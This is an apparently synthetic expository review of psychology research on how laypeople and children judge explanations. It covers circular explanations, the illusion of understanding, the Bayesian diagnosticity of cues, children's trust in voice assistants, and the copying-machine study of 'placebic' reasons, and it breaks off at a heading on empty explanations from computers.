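# How laypeople judge the quality of explanations

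## What it means to judge an explanation one could not have written

People regularly judge explanations on subjects in which they have no training, as when a patient hears a doctor explain a symptom or a juror hears an engineer describe how a crane collapsed. Psychologists study these judgments mainly by asking people to rate the quality of short written explanations that differ in some feature, such as length or vocabulary. Much of their terminology comes from philosophers of science, who have argued for far longer about what makes an explanation good.

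A patient reads in a leaflet that an mRNA vaccine contains messenger RNA, a molecule with the instructions for building one protein from the surface of the virus. In the leaflet's account, her cells build the protein, and her immune system reacts to it and afterwards recognises the real virus more quickly. She can follow every sentence, but she doesn't know enough to tell whether cells really take up and read such instructions, and a leaflet with a false step might read just as well. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) use the same example in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* to introduce a "puzzle of ignorance". Laypeople, meaning people without specialised training in the topic, get much of their science from explanations that they lack the training to check.

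### Explanations, phenomena and mechanisms

An explanation answers a "why" or "how" question, and the phenomenon is the fact or event that someone wants explained. Lombrozo, in *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), points out that even a very short explanation contains more than it states. Someone who explains a forest fire by lightning names a cause, but also takes a general pattern for granted (lightning can start fires) and selects what is relevant, leaving out the oxygen in the air and the sound of the thunder. Most adults already know that pattern, but the patient does not know the corresponding one about cells and RNA, so she has to take it on trust.

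Many scientific explanations describe a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism as parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a particular way, are responsible for a phenomenon. In its example, the greenhouse effect, visible and ultraviolet sunlight passes through the atmosphere and the Earth gives off infrared radiation in return, which greenhouse gases absorb, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out.

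An explanation can also name a cause but leave out the mechanism. "Greenhouse gases warm the planet" is true, but it has an explanatory gap, a missing step between the stated cause and the phenomenon. A circular explanation is worse because it restates the phenomenon without giving a cause or reason, as in "the vaccine works because it protects people against the disease."

### Accuracy, comprehensibility, satisfaction and understanding

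Suppose the patient calls her leaflet good. She might mean that its content is accurate, that its wording was easy to follow (comprehensibility), that it felt like a good answer (satisfaction), or that she now understands how the vaccine works. An explanation can have some of these qualities without the others, and a participant's answer to one general question about quality doesn't reveal which they had in mind. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore asked separately how satisfying and how comprehensible an explanation was, and found that technical vocabulary could raise satisfaction while lowering comprehensibility.

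Understanding is the hardest of the four to measure because a rating is not enough. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability rather than an experience. People who understand something can control it, predict what it will do, or answer questions about what would happen if things were different. For example, the patient could be asked whether the vaccine can give her the disease. If she has grasped that the injection contains instructions for a single protein and not for a whole virus, she can work out that it cannot, even if the leaflet doesn't say so. In one experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo similarly asked follow-up questions that participants could answer only from the content of a complete explanation.

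Understanding also comes in degrees and has different objects. In Ylikoski's example, one person understands a computer's software, another its hardware, and most people only how to use it. Ordinary language blurs these differences. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) notes that someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants operating instructions, not an account of radio waves. People who report that they understand how something works may have answered the easier question of whether they know how to use it.

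In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made two videos introducing the concept of force, matched for length and comprehensibility. One was correct, and the other rested on two common misconceptions, that a moving body stores force and that it needs a constant force to keep moving. They randomly assigned 149 learners, most of whom knew little physics, to watch one of the videos. Both groups believed equally strongly that they had understood, but those who watched the misleading video came away with more misconceptions and fewer correct ideas. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misleading video to produce the stronger belief because it fits everyday experience better. Their measure of belief has a weakness, because it combines learners' judgments of the video (whether it was correct and comprehensible) with judgments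 of themselves (whether they had understood and needed no more teaching).

The same paper describes a real German video that presents force as something a car or a person "has". By June 2021 it had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes, so about 98% of its ratings were likes.

### How much the feeling of understanding is worth

The patient may well finish the leaflet feeling that everything makes sense. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues that this feeling is poor evidence that the explanation is good. He describes it as a kind of confidence and traces it largely to two biases.

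Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it. In a study that Trout cites, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias. It can affect how people judge explanations because explanations come after the fact. Once people know how things turned out, the outcome seems inevitable and the explanation seems obvious.

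People can also be overconfident. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about causes of death and had them give the odds that each answer was right. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99% of the time but were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, answers were right only 85% to 90% of the time. People's calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched how often they were right, was poor.

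Trout adds cases from the history of science. Ptolemy was sure that the earth lay at the centre of the universe, and Galen that black bile caused melancholy. Darwin found natural selection deeply satisfying, and he was right, so the feeling accompanied both true and false theories. Trout worries most that people who have the feeling stop looking for a better explanation.

Ylikoski noticed a gap in Trout's argument, which cites no studies of how people judge explanations. Trout relies instead on a general overconfidence bias, which some critics think partly reflects the methods used to find it. Ylikoski prefers the evidence for a more specific effect, the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Trout's own figures also support a milder conclusion than his. People who gave the most extreme odds were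 right more often than people who gave 100 to 1, so their confidence was far too high but still tracked accuracy to some extent. Research on problem solving supports a similar conclusion. *Moment of (Perceived) Truth* (2021), a commentary on that research, accepts that "aha" experiences tend to accompany correct solutions, but urges caution about how much to conclude from this. However, someone who has solved a puzzle has usually done some checking along the way, while someone who reads a finished explanation may have done none.

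Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, compares the pleasure of explanation to orgasm to explain why people feel it. In her chapter of *Explanation and Cognition* (2000), she argues that sexual pleasure rewards behaviour that leads to reproduction, whether or not people intend to reproduce, and that the pleasure of explanation rewards them for working out what causes what. The search starts with an unsettled "hmm" and ends with an "aha". Gopnik sees this drive in two-year-olds who keep provoking their parents, despite the anger, as they find out how other people's wishes differ from their own. *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood* (2020) similarly defines explanation-seeking curiosity as an emotional drive state and treats it as an important source of children's learning.

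Gopnik and Trout disagree less than it first seems, because a drive can serve people well over a lifetime and still misfire on a given occasion, as Gopnik's own comparison implies. Ylikoski also regards the feeling as fallible but useful, since complete understanding of anything would take far too long and people need some signal that they know enough to carry on. How well the feeling serves them probably depends a good deal on whether they later discover their mistakes. A child with a wrong idea about a toy soon finds that it does not behave as expected, while the patient may never learn that their idea about mRNA is wrong.

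### Relying on other people's knowledge

No one can check most of what they believe. Societies divide cognitive labour. People, including scientists, specialise in some subjects and depend on other people for the rest. Ylikoski observes that scientists are not really competent to assess work outside their own narrow fields, so they fall back on indirect signs such as reputation and the standing of the field.

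The patient must also rely on indirect signs. Some of these are surface cues, such as length or jargon, which she can notice without assessing whether the explanation's content is right. She cannot do without cues altogether, so using them is not in itself a mistake. Cruz and Lombrozo make the same point about readers who like an explanation containing terms they do not understand. Such readers may be treating an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for an expert's knowledge, and they may be right that some expert has that knowledge. They go wrong when they mistake it for their own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) warns that this confusion may grow as search engines and AI systems make more answers easy to find.

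### When a cue carries information

A cue is useful to a reader if it occurs more often with good explanations than with bad ones. Such a cue is diagnostic, and the likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic it is:

likelihood ratio = P(cue | good explanation) / P(cue | bad explanation)

The top line is the probability that a good explanation has the cue, and the bottom line is the probability that a bad one has it. Bayes' rule then gives the reader's new odds that the explanation is good:

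odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

As an invented example, suppose the patient has 200 leaflets, 100 good and 100 bad, so the starting odds that a leaflet is good are 1 to 1. If 60% of the good leaflets and 30% of the bad ones state a step between cause and effect, the likelihood ratio is 60/30 = 2, and a leaflet with such a step has odds of 2 to 1 of being good. This matches the count, since 60 of the 90 leaflets with the step are good. Now suppose that 95% of the good leaflets and 95% of the bad ones have no spelling mistakes. The ratio is 1, so correct spelling leaves the odds unchanged, even though it can feel reassuring because nearly every good leaflet has it.

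The starting odds matter as much as the cue does. If only one leaflet in five were good, the odds would start at 1 to 4, and a cue with a ratio of 2 would raise them to 1 to 2, so the leaflet would still more likely be bad than good. The patient can multiply the ratios of several cues only if the cues are independent among the good leaflets and among the bad ones. Long texts tend to contain more technical terms, so if she treats length and jargon as separate signs of quality, she counts some of the same evidence twice.

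A likelihood ratio also holds only for a particular body of explanations. If the writers of bad leaflets learned to spell out a plausible step, and 60% of them did, the ratio would be 1 instead of 2. The good leaflets would not have changed, and the patient could not notice the difference from any single leaflet.

### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Readers can differ in two ways that are easy to mix up. Discrimination is the ability to accept correct explanations more often than incorrect ones. Acceptance bias is a readiness to accept explanations whether or not they are correct.

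Suppose a reader judges 100 explanations, 50 right and 50 wrong. She accepts 35 of the right ones and rejects 35 of the wrong ones, so 70 of her judgments are correct. An editor then polishes the prose of all 100 without changing their content, and a second reader, otherwise just like the first, accepts 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. She also makes 70 correct judgments, and the gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong explanations is the same as the first reader's, 40 percentage points. Discrimination has hardly changed, but acceptance bias has increased. Overreliance, the acceptance of wrong explanations, has also increased, from 15 cases to 20.

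A third reader accepts 45 of the 50 right explanations and 45 of the 50 wrong ones, so she cannot tell them apart at all. A researcher who showed her only right explanations would see her accept 90% of them and might think she was an excellent judge. A test of discrimination therefore needs wrong explanations as well as right ones.

### How researchers measure lay judgments

In the standard experiment, participants read about a phenomenon and an explanation of it, then rate the explanation on a numbered scale. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, describe a well-known earlier example in which each explanation was either good or circular, and came with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience only restated, in terms of the brain, what the reader had already learned. For instance, it replaced a phrase about how people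 process faces with one about how a certain brain area responds to faces.

Each explanation has four versions: good or circular, with or without the neuroscience. Researchers can compare good versions with circular ones to see whether readers respond to content, and versions with and without the neuroscience to see whether readers respond to the addition. If the neuroscience raises ratings of good and circular explanations equally, the result resembles a rise in acceptance bias. If it raises ratings of the circular ones more, the gap narrows and discrimination falls. The parallel is rough, because a reader can rate an explanation a point higher and still not believe it.

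Researchers also have to choose between within-subject and between-subject designs. In a within-subject design, each participant rates explanations both with and without the feature under study. Because each person's ratings are compared with their own, it matters less that some people rate more harshly than others, and the experiment needs fewer people. But participants may notice what varies and guess what the researcher is testing. In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one kind of explanation, which is closer to the situation of a patient reading a single leaflet. Cruz and Lombrozo used both designs to study jargon. After several within-subject experiments, they showed each of 1,012 participants only one kind of explanation, presented it as a social media post, and dropped a question about jargon that might have drawn attention to it. Jargon still made circular explanations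 more satisfying.

The number of explanations deserves as much attention as the number of participants. Each of Cruz and Lombrozo's first three experiments had more than 700 participants but covered only three topics. That is enough participants to draw conclusions about readers, but three topics are rather few for conclusions about explanations in general.

Researchers usually ask experts to decide which explanations are good. In the neuroscience example, expert neuroscientists agreed that the added text did not explain why the phenomenon happened. Critics can reasonably reply that it may have improved the explanations in some other way. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that a lay reader might learn from jargon that a phenomenon has an underlying cause or belongs to a larger system. An expert already knows this and could easily overlook the benefit. Weisberg and colleagues avoided the problem by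 asking their 82 participants which methods, such as analysing neural activity or analysing human behaviour, would help scientists to answer a given question, without showing them any explanations. However, their answers show what kind of science people expect to be useful, not how they judge an explanation once they have read it.

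## How children come to detect circular explanations

Children take years to learn to spot circular explanations reliably, although experiments with adults often use them as examples of bad explanations because they look easy to spot. Some three-year-olds already prefer a real reason to a restatement when they hear both. But in one experiment, even ten-year-olds gave circular explanations middling ratings on average when they heard each one on its own.

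### Circular, incomplete and false explanations

In *Priešmokyklinio ir pradinio mokyklinio amžiaus vaikų gebėjimas vertinti paaiškinimų kokybę*, Daugirdienė, Brandišauskienė and Endriuškienė (2016) studied how Lithuanian children judge explanations. They wrote two answers to the question of why an iron ship does not sink. The circular answer was, in effect, that the ship stays on top of the water as it sails, which anyone who asks the question already knows. The better answer was that the ship pushes water aside, and the more it pushes aside, the greater the force with which it rises.

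An answer can also be incomplete or false. "It floats because of its shape" is incomplete. Shape does matter, since the same iron rolled into a ball would sink, but the answer doesn't explain how the shape makes the iron float. "It floats because iron is lighter than water" is false, but it has no such gap and would be a decent explanation if it were true.

A child can reject a circular explanation just by comparing it with the question, whereas rejecting a false one requires some knowledge of the subject. Circularity is therefore a convenient test for young children, who know little about most subjects. Corriveau and Kurkul (2014), in *Why Does Rain Fall?*, chose it partly because it let them vary the structure of an explanation while keeping its length, vocabulary and reading difficulty about the same.

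The explanations used to test children are not always clearly circular or clearly good. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes, as a circular explanation, the statement that aeroplanes can fly because they go fast enough to stay in the air. Speed is part of the reason, even though the explanation sounds empty. One of the paper's good explanations, which Corriveau and Kurkul had used earlier, is that it rains because clouds fill with water and get too heavy. This treats a cloud as a kind of container and doesn't say how the water got there. A child who prefers it to "water falls from the sky" has noticed that it adds information, but may not know whether the information is right.

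### Choosing the better of two explanations

In 2008, Baum, Danovitch and Keil published an early study of 77 children's ability to detect circular explanations. According to Daugirdienė and colleagues, six-year-olds in the first experiment heard a short circular explanation, a long circular one and a long noncircular one. They mostly dismissed the short one at once and hesitated between the other two. Length probably influenced them in part, although they did lean towards the noncircular explanation over a circular one of nearly the same length. A second experiment compared six-year-olds with second and fourth graders, and only the oldest group, aged about ten, firmly preferred noncircular explanations.

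Corriveau and Kurkul tested younger children on more familiar subjects, such as rain, plants and cars. Each child saw pictures of two women in different-coloured shirts. An experimenter read out what each woman thought, and the child said or pointed to which was right. One woman always gave noncircular explanations and the other always gave circular ones. In the first experiment, with 33 children, the explanations averaged 27 words. Five-year-olds chose the noncircular explanation an average of 3.5 times out of 4. Three-year-olds chose it 2.17 times, about the rate expected from guessing. The second experiment, with 32 other children, used explanations of fewer than 13 words. Three-year-olds then averaged 2.56, slightly but significantly better than guessing.

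Corriveau and Kurkul suggest that the long explanations overloaded the three-year-olds' memory. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With only 16 or 17 children in each group, the rise in the three-year-olds' scores from 2.17 to 2.56 could easily be chance. The five-year-olds' scores fell slightly, from 3.5 to 3.12, although they too should have found short explanations easier to remember.

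The children then heard the same two women disagree about unfamiliar objects. Both women now gave noncircular and equally plausible explanations, so a child's only reason to prefer one was how she had explained things before. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds both tended to side with the woman who had given noncircular explanations earlier, on average a little over 2.5 times out of 4. Only the five-year-olds also preferred her made-up names for objects ("foppick" against "tillen", for example), and only they reliably said that she had been better at explaining. Across both experiments, 40 of the 65 children had picked the noncircular explanation at least three times out of four. Of these, 58% later sided with the better explainer on at least six of the eight questions about new objects, compared with 16% of the other children. Children seem to find a speaker somewhat less credible after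 she gives a circular explanation, mainly if they notice that it is circular.

Every explanation in these experiments contained the word "because", so the children could not use the word to choose between them, as they otherwise might have. In *The power of well-connected arguments*, by Bernard, Mercier and Clément (2012), two speakers disagreed about where an object was and gave similar reasons, but only one introduced the reason with "because". Three-year-olds chose at chance. Corriveau and Kurkul report that four- and five-year-olds searched where the speaker who said "because" had told them to look. By about four, then, children respond to the form of a reason as well as to its content.

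### Circular reasons for believing something

An explanation shows why something is so, while an argument gives grounds for believing it. Children seem to detect circularity earlier in arguments than in explanations. Mercier, Bernard and Clément, in *Early sensitivity to arguments* (2013), told 84 children aged three to five, and a group of adults, stories about a girl looking for her dog. Two characters pointed in opposite directions. One said the dog had gone this way because she had seen him go in this direction, and the other said he had gone this way because he went in this direction. All age groups favoured the eyewitness.

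This task is easier than judging an explanation of rain. A child only needs to know that people who have seen something are likely to be right about it. This may be why three-year-olds succeeded, while six-year-olds in the study by Baum and colleagues wavered.

Yet some older participants did worse than the youngest. Jarrett (2014), in *Three-year-olds show greater suspicion of circular arguments than adults*, reports that a minority of the four-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults chose the circular argument every time, but no three-year-old did. In a second task, one character gave a circular argument for where a cat had gone and the other made a claim with no argument. Four- and five-year-olds preferred the circular argument, while three-year-olds and adults did not. Mercier, Bernard and Clément suspect that the older children hear a circular argument as a sign of authority, like "because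 I say so". But only the circular argument contained the word "because", so the children may have been responding to that word, as they did in the experiments on hidden objects. Authority also does not seem to make up for a circular explanation when a better one is available, since Chinese and American children of about six prefer noncircular explanations even when the speaker who gives them is subordinate to the one who gives circular ones.

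In *Evidence that two-year-old children are sensitive to information presented in arguments*, Castelain, Bernard and Mercier (2017) tested still younger children. They showed two-year-olds ambiguous pictures, such as a cross between a bird and a fish, and asked what each picture was. Someone then contradicted the child and gave an argument. The researchers found that even children this young were sensitive to the information in the arguments.

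Most early studies tested children from Western middle-class homes, where parents tend to ask and answer many "why" questions. *Japanese preschoolers' evaluation of circular and non-circular arguments* (Mercier, Sudo and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat of the lost-dog experiment with children aged four to six in a traditional Maya community in Guatemala. Parents in such communities argue with their children much less, but the children still favoured the eyewitness.

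Mercier and colleagues then ran the experiment in Tokyo. Over three stories, 28 five-year-olds chose the eyewitness 62% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing. Their choices got worse, from 71% in the first story to 46% in the third, and the experimenter thought the repetition had baffled them. The Japanese sentences also included *yo*, a particle that expresses certainty, so both characters may have sounded equally sure. In a new version with one story and no *yo*, 32 of 41 children (78%) chose the eyewitness, but because both things changed at once, it is unclear which helped. On the first story, the comparable figures were 57% for Swiss and 73% for Maya children. The differences were not statistically significant, but with about 30 children in each of those two groups, the comparison could have missed fairly large differences.

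### Judging an explanation on its own

A child who asks a parent or teacher a question usually gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with. In *Children’s success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, Mills, Danovitch and colleagues (2017) therefore asked 53 children aged six, eight and ten to rate single explanations before choosing between pairs. The explanations were about unfamiliar animals. For example, the circular answer to why pangolins climb trees was that there are trees around for them to climb, and the noncircular answer was that they eat insects that live in trees. Children rated the explanations on a picture scale from two thumbs down to two thumbs up.

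Six-, eight- and ten-year-olds all chose the noncircular explanation more often than chance when they heard both. When they heard explanations singly, the eight- and ten-year-olds clearly rated the noncircular ones higher, but the six-year-olds did not. Among the six-year-olds, 70% picked the noncircular explanation in most of the eight pairs, compared with about 36% expected from guessing. Only 55% gave noncircular explanations a higher average rating when they heard them singly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. So the six-year-olds did much better than guessing only when they could compare explanations. All of the ten-year-olds and 94% of the eight-year-olds both picked the noncircular explanation in most pairs and rated noncircular explanations higher on average.

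Children may detect contradictions in the same order. Mills and colleagues note that children can tell which of two speakers has contradicted herself by age four, but do not notice a contradiction in a single simple claim, such as that a glass is both full and empty, until they are six or seven. Daugirdienė and colleagues describe a study by Anderson and Beal in which even children aged nine to eleven often missed inconsistencies in short passages, although they often said that the consistent version was easier to understand.

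Children can also rate a circular explanation lower than a better one without thinking it bad. In the first study by Mills and colleagues, only the ten-year-olds rated circular explanations below the midpoint of the scale. A second study, with 87 children, switched to "how" questions, which have more straightforward answers than "why" questions, and told the children to judge how well each explanation answered the question, not whether it was true. This time even the six-year-olds rated the noncircular explanations higher, but no age group rated the circular ones below the midpoint. The children were willing to use the low end of the scale for nonsensical answers and for true statements about the animal that had nothing to do with the question.

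Mills and colleagues think that children struggle to keep an unfamiliar question in mind while they listen to the answer, so they do not always notice that it adds nothing. Some of their leniency may also be reasonable. Pangolins could not climb trees without trees nearby, so the circular answer mentions a condition for climbing.

In the second study, older children tended to rate noncircular explanations higher (a correlation of 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation). The correlation between age and ratings of circular explanations was −0.16, too weak to distinguish from chance. Older children may be better judges partly because they rate good explanations higher, not just because they rate bad ones lower. Children who rated noncircular explanations highly also tended to rate circular ones slightly higher (a correlation of 0.21), so some of them were probably just generous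 raters, which resembles acceptance bias.

Mills and colleagues conclude that earlier research may have overestimated young children's ability to detect circularity, because it nearly always let them compare two explanations. Familiar topics probably helped too. The five-year-olds who did well in Corriveau and Kurkul's experiments heard about rain and flowers, while the six-year-olds who struggled heard about pangolins. The experiments also differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the topic.

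### Realising that one needs to know more

Much younger children notice when they haven't had a real answer. Frazier, Gelman and Wellman (2009) studied how children aged two to four reacted to adults' answers to their questions. As Daugirdienė and colleagues recount, even two-year-olds who got no explanation asked again or offered one of their own. Children who got an explanation seemed satisfied, and sometimes asked a further question about the same topic. Explanations are often longer than empty replies, so the children might just have liked longer answers. To test this, Frazier and her colleagues had an experimenter use toys, pictures and books to prompt questions, then give prepared answers of equal length. The children still reacted differently to explanations and nonexplanations.

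Some nonexplanations in this research merely restated the question, which comes close to a circular explanation. Differences between the tasks may explain why preschoolers objected to nonexplanations that six-year-olds let pass. The preschoolers had asked the questions themselves and wanted to know the answers, while the six-year-olds were rating other people's answers to questions about animals they had probably never heard of. A child can also ask again without being able to say what was wrong with the first answer, whereas rating an answer requires judging it.

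Mills and colleagues tested whether noticing a weak explanation makes children want to learn more by laying out cards with facts about the animals and letting the children take home as many as they liked. In the second study, children who gave circular explanations lower ratings took more cards. The correlation was −0.24, so the ratings accounted for about 6% of the variation in how many cards children took. It was still −0.21 after the researchers controlled for verbal intelligence, which therefore explained little of the link. In the first study, the link was statistically significant only among the eight- and ten-year-olds. The researchers analysed these children separately because the six-year-olds had not reliably told weak explanations from strong ones.

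Mills and colleagues speculate that children who notice a gap in an explanation will look for the missing information, but their results so far support only a more general link between listening critically and seeking information. Critical children took more cards about all the animals, including those for which they had already heard a good explanation. Perhaps recognising one empty answer makes children want information of any kind, or perhaps children who are more curious to begin with also listen more critically. The cards were also a poor place to look for the missing information, because each gave general facts about an animal and did not answer the particular question.

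An incomplete explanation should be harder to detect than a circular one. It adds information that the question doesn't contain, so comparing it with the question won't expose the problem. A child who hears that an iron ship floats because of its shape has to try to work out how the shape keeps the ship up, and get stuck, to notice what is missing. Children tend to overestimate their understanding, and those who think they already understand ships have little reason to try.

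### What children hear at home

Daugirdienė and colleagues worry that children who often hear answers like "it is so because it is so" will get used to them, stop asking, and give similar answers themselves. Kurkul and Corriveau (2018) similarly suggest that children may learn from other people through a cycle of question, explanation and follow-up. If so, a poor explanation could do harm beyond the question at hand. Mills, Danovitch and others later found some indirect support for this, in that the characteristics of parents' science explanations predict what their children know. However, parents who explain well may also read more to their children or know more science, so the explanations may not be the cause.

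The Maya results suggest that children do not need to hear many arguments at home to prefer a good argument to a circular one. They provide little evidence about the harder task of judging a single explanation, which researchers have studied in a much narrower range of families. Corriveau and Kurkul recruited through preschools and a museum that serve mostly middle- and upper-middle-class families, and did not record family income or education. Haber and colleagues recorded both, and about 77% of the caregivers in their first experiment had at least a bachelor's degree.

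### Explanations from voice assistants

Many children now ask machines questions, as well as their parents. Haber and colleagues cite figures showing that 41% of American children have a voice assistant such as Alexa at home. They tested whether 310 children aged four to six would hold an assistant's explanations to the same standard as a person's. In video calls, the children saw pictures of the assistant they knew best and of either another child or a teacher. They said which of the two they would rather ask about five science topics, such as how fish breathe under water. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each, one circular and one noncircular, and asked whose explanation they liked.

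Before they heard any explanations, most children wanted to ask the assistant. Afterwards, most also sided with it over both the other child and the teacher. They tended to call the assistant good at explaining even when all its explanations had been circular, but only about half called the teacher good at explaining when the teacher's explanations were circular.

Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. Their experiment with the other child mostly supports this, but their experiment with the teacher does not. In the teacher experiment, more children sided with the assistant across the five topics when its explanations were noncircular than when they were circular. When asked who was better at answering science questions, children favoured the assistant if it had given the noncircular explanations, but split about evenly if the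 teacher had. Better explanations from the teacher could therefore cancel the assistant's initial advantage. Even so, only 7 of 143 children in the experiment with the other child and 14 of 167 in the one with the teacher mentioned the explanations when they said who was better and why.

Some of the assistant's advantage may come from the study's design, as Haber and colleagues acknowledge. The assistant was the brand each child knew best, while the teacher and the other child were strangers shown in a picture. A child's own teacher might have done better. The children also couldn't ask either source follow-up questions, which even two-year-olds do when an answer is uninformative.

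## How adults respond to reasons that say nothing

Adults also sometimes accept an empty reason, though less readily than the most famous experiment has led many people to believe. In that experiment, a stranger asked people for a favour and the researchers counted how many said yes, but nobody was asked to rate an explanation. Other researchers have since asked people to judge circular arguments directly, or have attached empty explanations to advice from computers.

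### The copying machine

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The researchers called the empty reason "placebic". The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy, and the request counted as small if the other person had more pages and large if they had fewer.

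The numbers who agreed were as follows:

| | Small request | Large request |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the request was small, but no better than giving no reason when the request was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, and that they pay attention to the reason's content only when the favour would inconvenience them.

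Popular accounts usually leave out the large requests. Liberman (2009), in Language Log's *Generalization and truth*, found this omission in the published version of Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, where Kahneman claimed that people rejected the bare request and accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation. But across both sizes of request, 38% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 63% when given the real one. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, found a similar claim in a recent business book that counts "because" among its "magic words".

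Even the accurate version is based on few people. For the small request, 14 of the 15 people who heard the empty reason agreed, compared with 9 of the 15 who heard no reason. Gelman calculates a gap of 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, which is only just statistically significant. The evidence that the empty reason helped more with small requests than with large ones is weaker still, with an estimated difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19. Langer and colleagues did predict the pattern beforehand, which counts in its favour, but the man who ran half of the sessions knew the prediction. Nearly everyone who heard either reason agreed to the small request, so a real reason had almost no room to do better than an empty one.

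### Later experiments with the same request

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested different reasons at the copying machine. In the first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". Both reasons contain "because", so people must have taken in what came after it. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original 1978 result. In these studies, people also agreed less often to requests with a reason the experimenter could have controlled, such as not wanting to wait, than to the 1978 requests.

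Langer and colleagues replied that these results did not change their position, since "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." As Gelman points out, this is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous. It is also hard to refute unless someone can predict when people will be mindful.

*Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009) reports that Key, Edlund, Sagarin and Bizer repeated the experiment with 129 students to see whether personality mattered. Students who enjoy thinking hard gave way as often as the others. This is weak evidence against the idea that people give way because they aren't thinking, although even people who enjoy thinking hard can give little thought to a request at a photocopier.

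Whatever the true size of the effect, whether people agree to a favour is a poor measure of how they judge explanations. Most people agreed to the small request without being given a reason, so they didn't need a good one. Someone could find "because I have to make copies" ridiculous and still step aside because arguing would take longer. Liberman suggests that some people may have agreed out of pity or bemusement, and notes that the request without a reason was also shorter than the other two. The researchers did not ask anyone what they thought of the reason.

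Another experiment in the 1978 paper has the same problem. Langer and colleagues sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked them only to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the 10 who got the memo as an unsigned request, the form most of their memos took, returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 who got it in other forms. Langer and colleagues call this mindless, but a secretary who noticed that the memo was odd might still have decided that returning it was less trouble than asking about it.

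### When people call an argument circular

In Lance Rips's *Circular Reasoning* (2002), participants read dialogues in which one speaker defended a claim, and judged whether the argument was circular and whether it was reasonable. They called an argument circular mainly when the speaker repeated an earlier claim within the same line of justification. Whether the speakers already agreed on the claim made little difference to that judgment, but it did affect whether participants found the argument reasonable. The place of the repetition mattered much less to judgments of reasonableness. Brem (2003), in *Structure and pragmatics in informal argument*, takes the study as further evidence that both the structure of an everyday argument and its use in conversation matter.

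Adults can recognise that an argument is circular and still not object to it. Ulrike Hahn, Mike Oaksford and their colleagues have argued that this can be rational, because some circular arguments do support their conclusions. They treat an argument as evidence and ask how much it should change the probability of the conclusion.

Suppose John says there is a thunderstorm because he heard thunder. When asked how he knows the noise was thunder and not an aeroplane, he answers that there is a storm. His argument is circular, but the loud noise he heard is still evidence of a storm. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of a storm was 30% beforehand, or odds of 3 to 7. If John is in a remote wood, he might have an 80% chance of hearing such a noise during a storm and a 10% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 80/10 = 8, so the odds rise to 24 to 7, a probability of about 77%. Near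 an airport, he might have a 60% chance of hearing such a noise without a storm, so the ratio is only 80/60 and the probability rises to about 36%.

The same circular words therefore go with strong evidence in the wood and weak evidence near the airport. John would be wrong to treat his new confidence in the storm as further evidence that he had heard thunder, and then count the noise again. In the wood, that would raise his confidence from 77% to about 96%, even though he had heard nothing more. If he had heard no noise and only repeated that there was a storm, the ratio would be 1 and nobody should change their mind.

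Some philosophers also think that circularity depends on the listener. In *Petitio Principii*, Sgaravatti considers an argument circular for people who would need good grounds for believing the conclusion before they could have good grounds for believing the premises. The same argument may then be circular for one person and informative for another. Philosophers disagree about whether an argument that begs the question can ever give someone a reason to believe its conclusion. Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that it can if, among other things, the listener has independent reasons to accept the premises but is not using them. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) rejects this proposal.

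An explanation can likewise be empty for one reader and not for another. "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits" would inform someone wondering when to claim a pension, but it adds nothing for someone who has just seen a computer give 70 as the best age, as participants had in one of the experiments below.

### Empty explanations from computers

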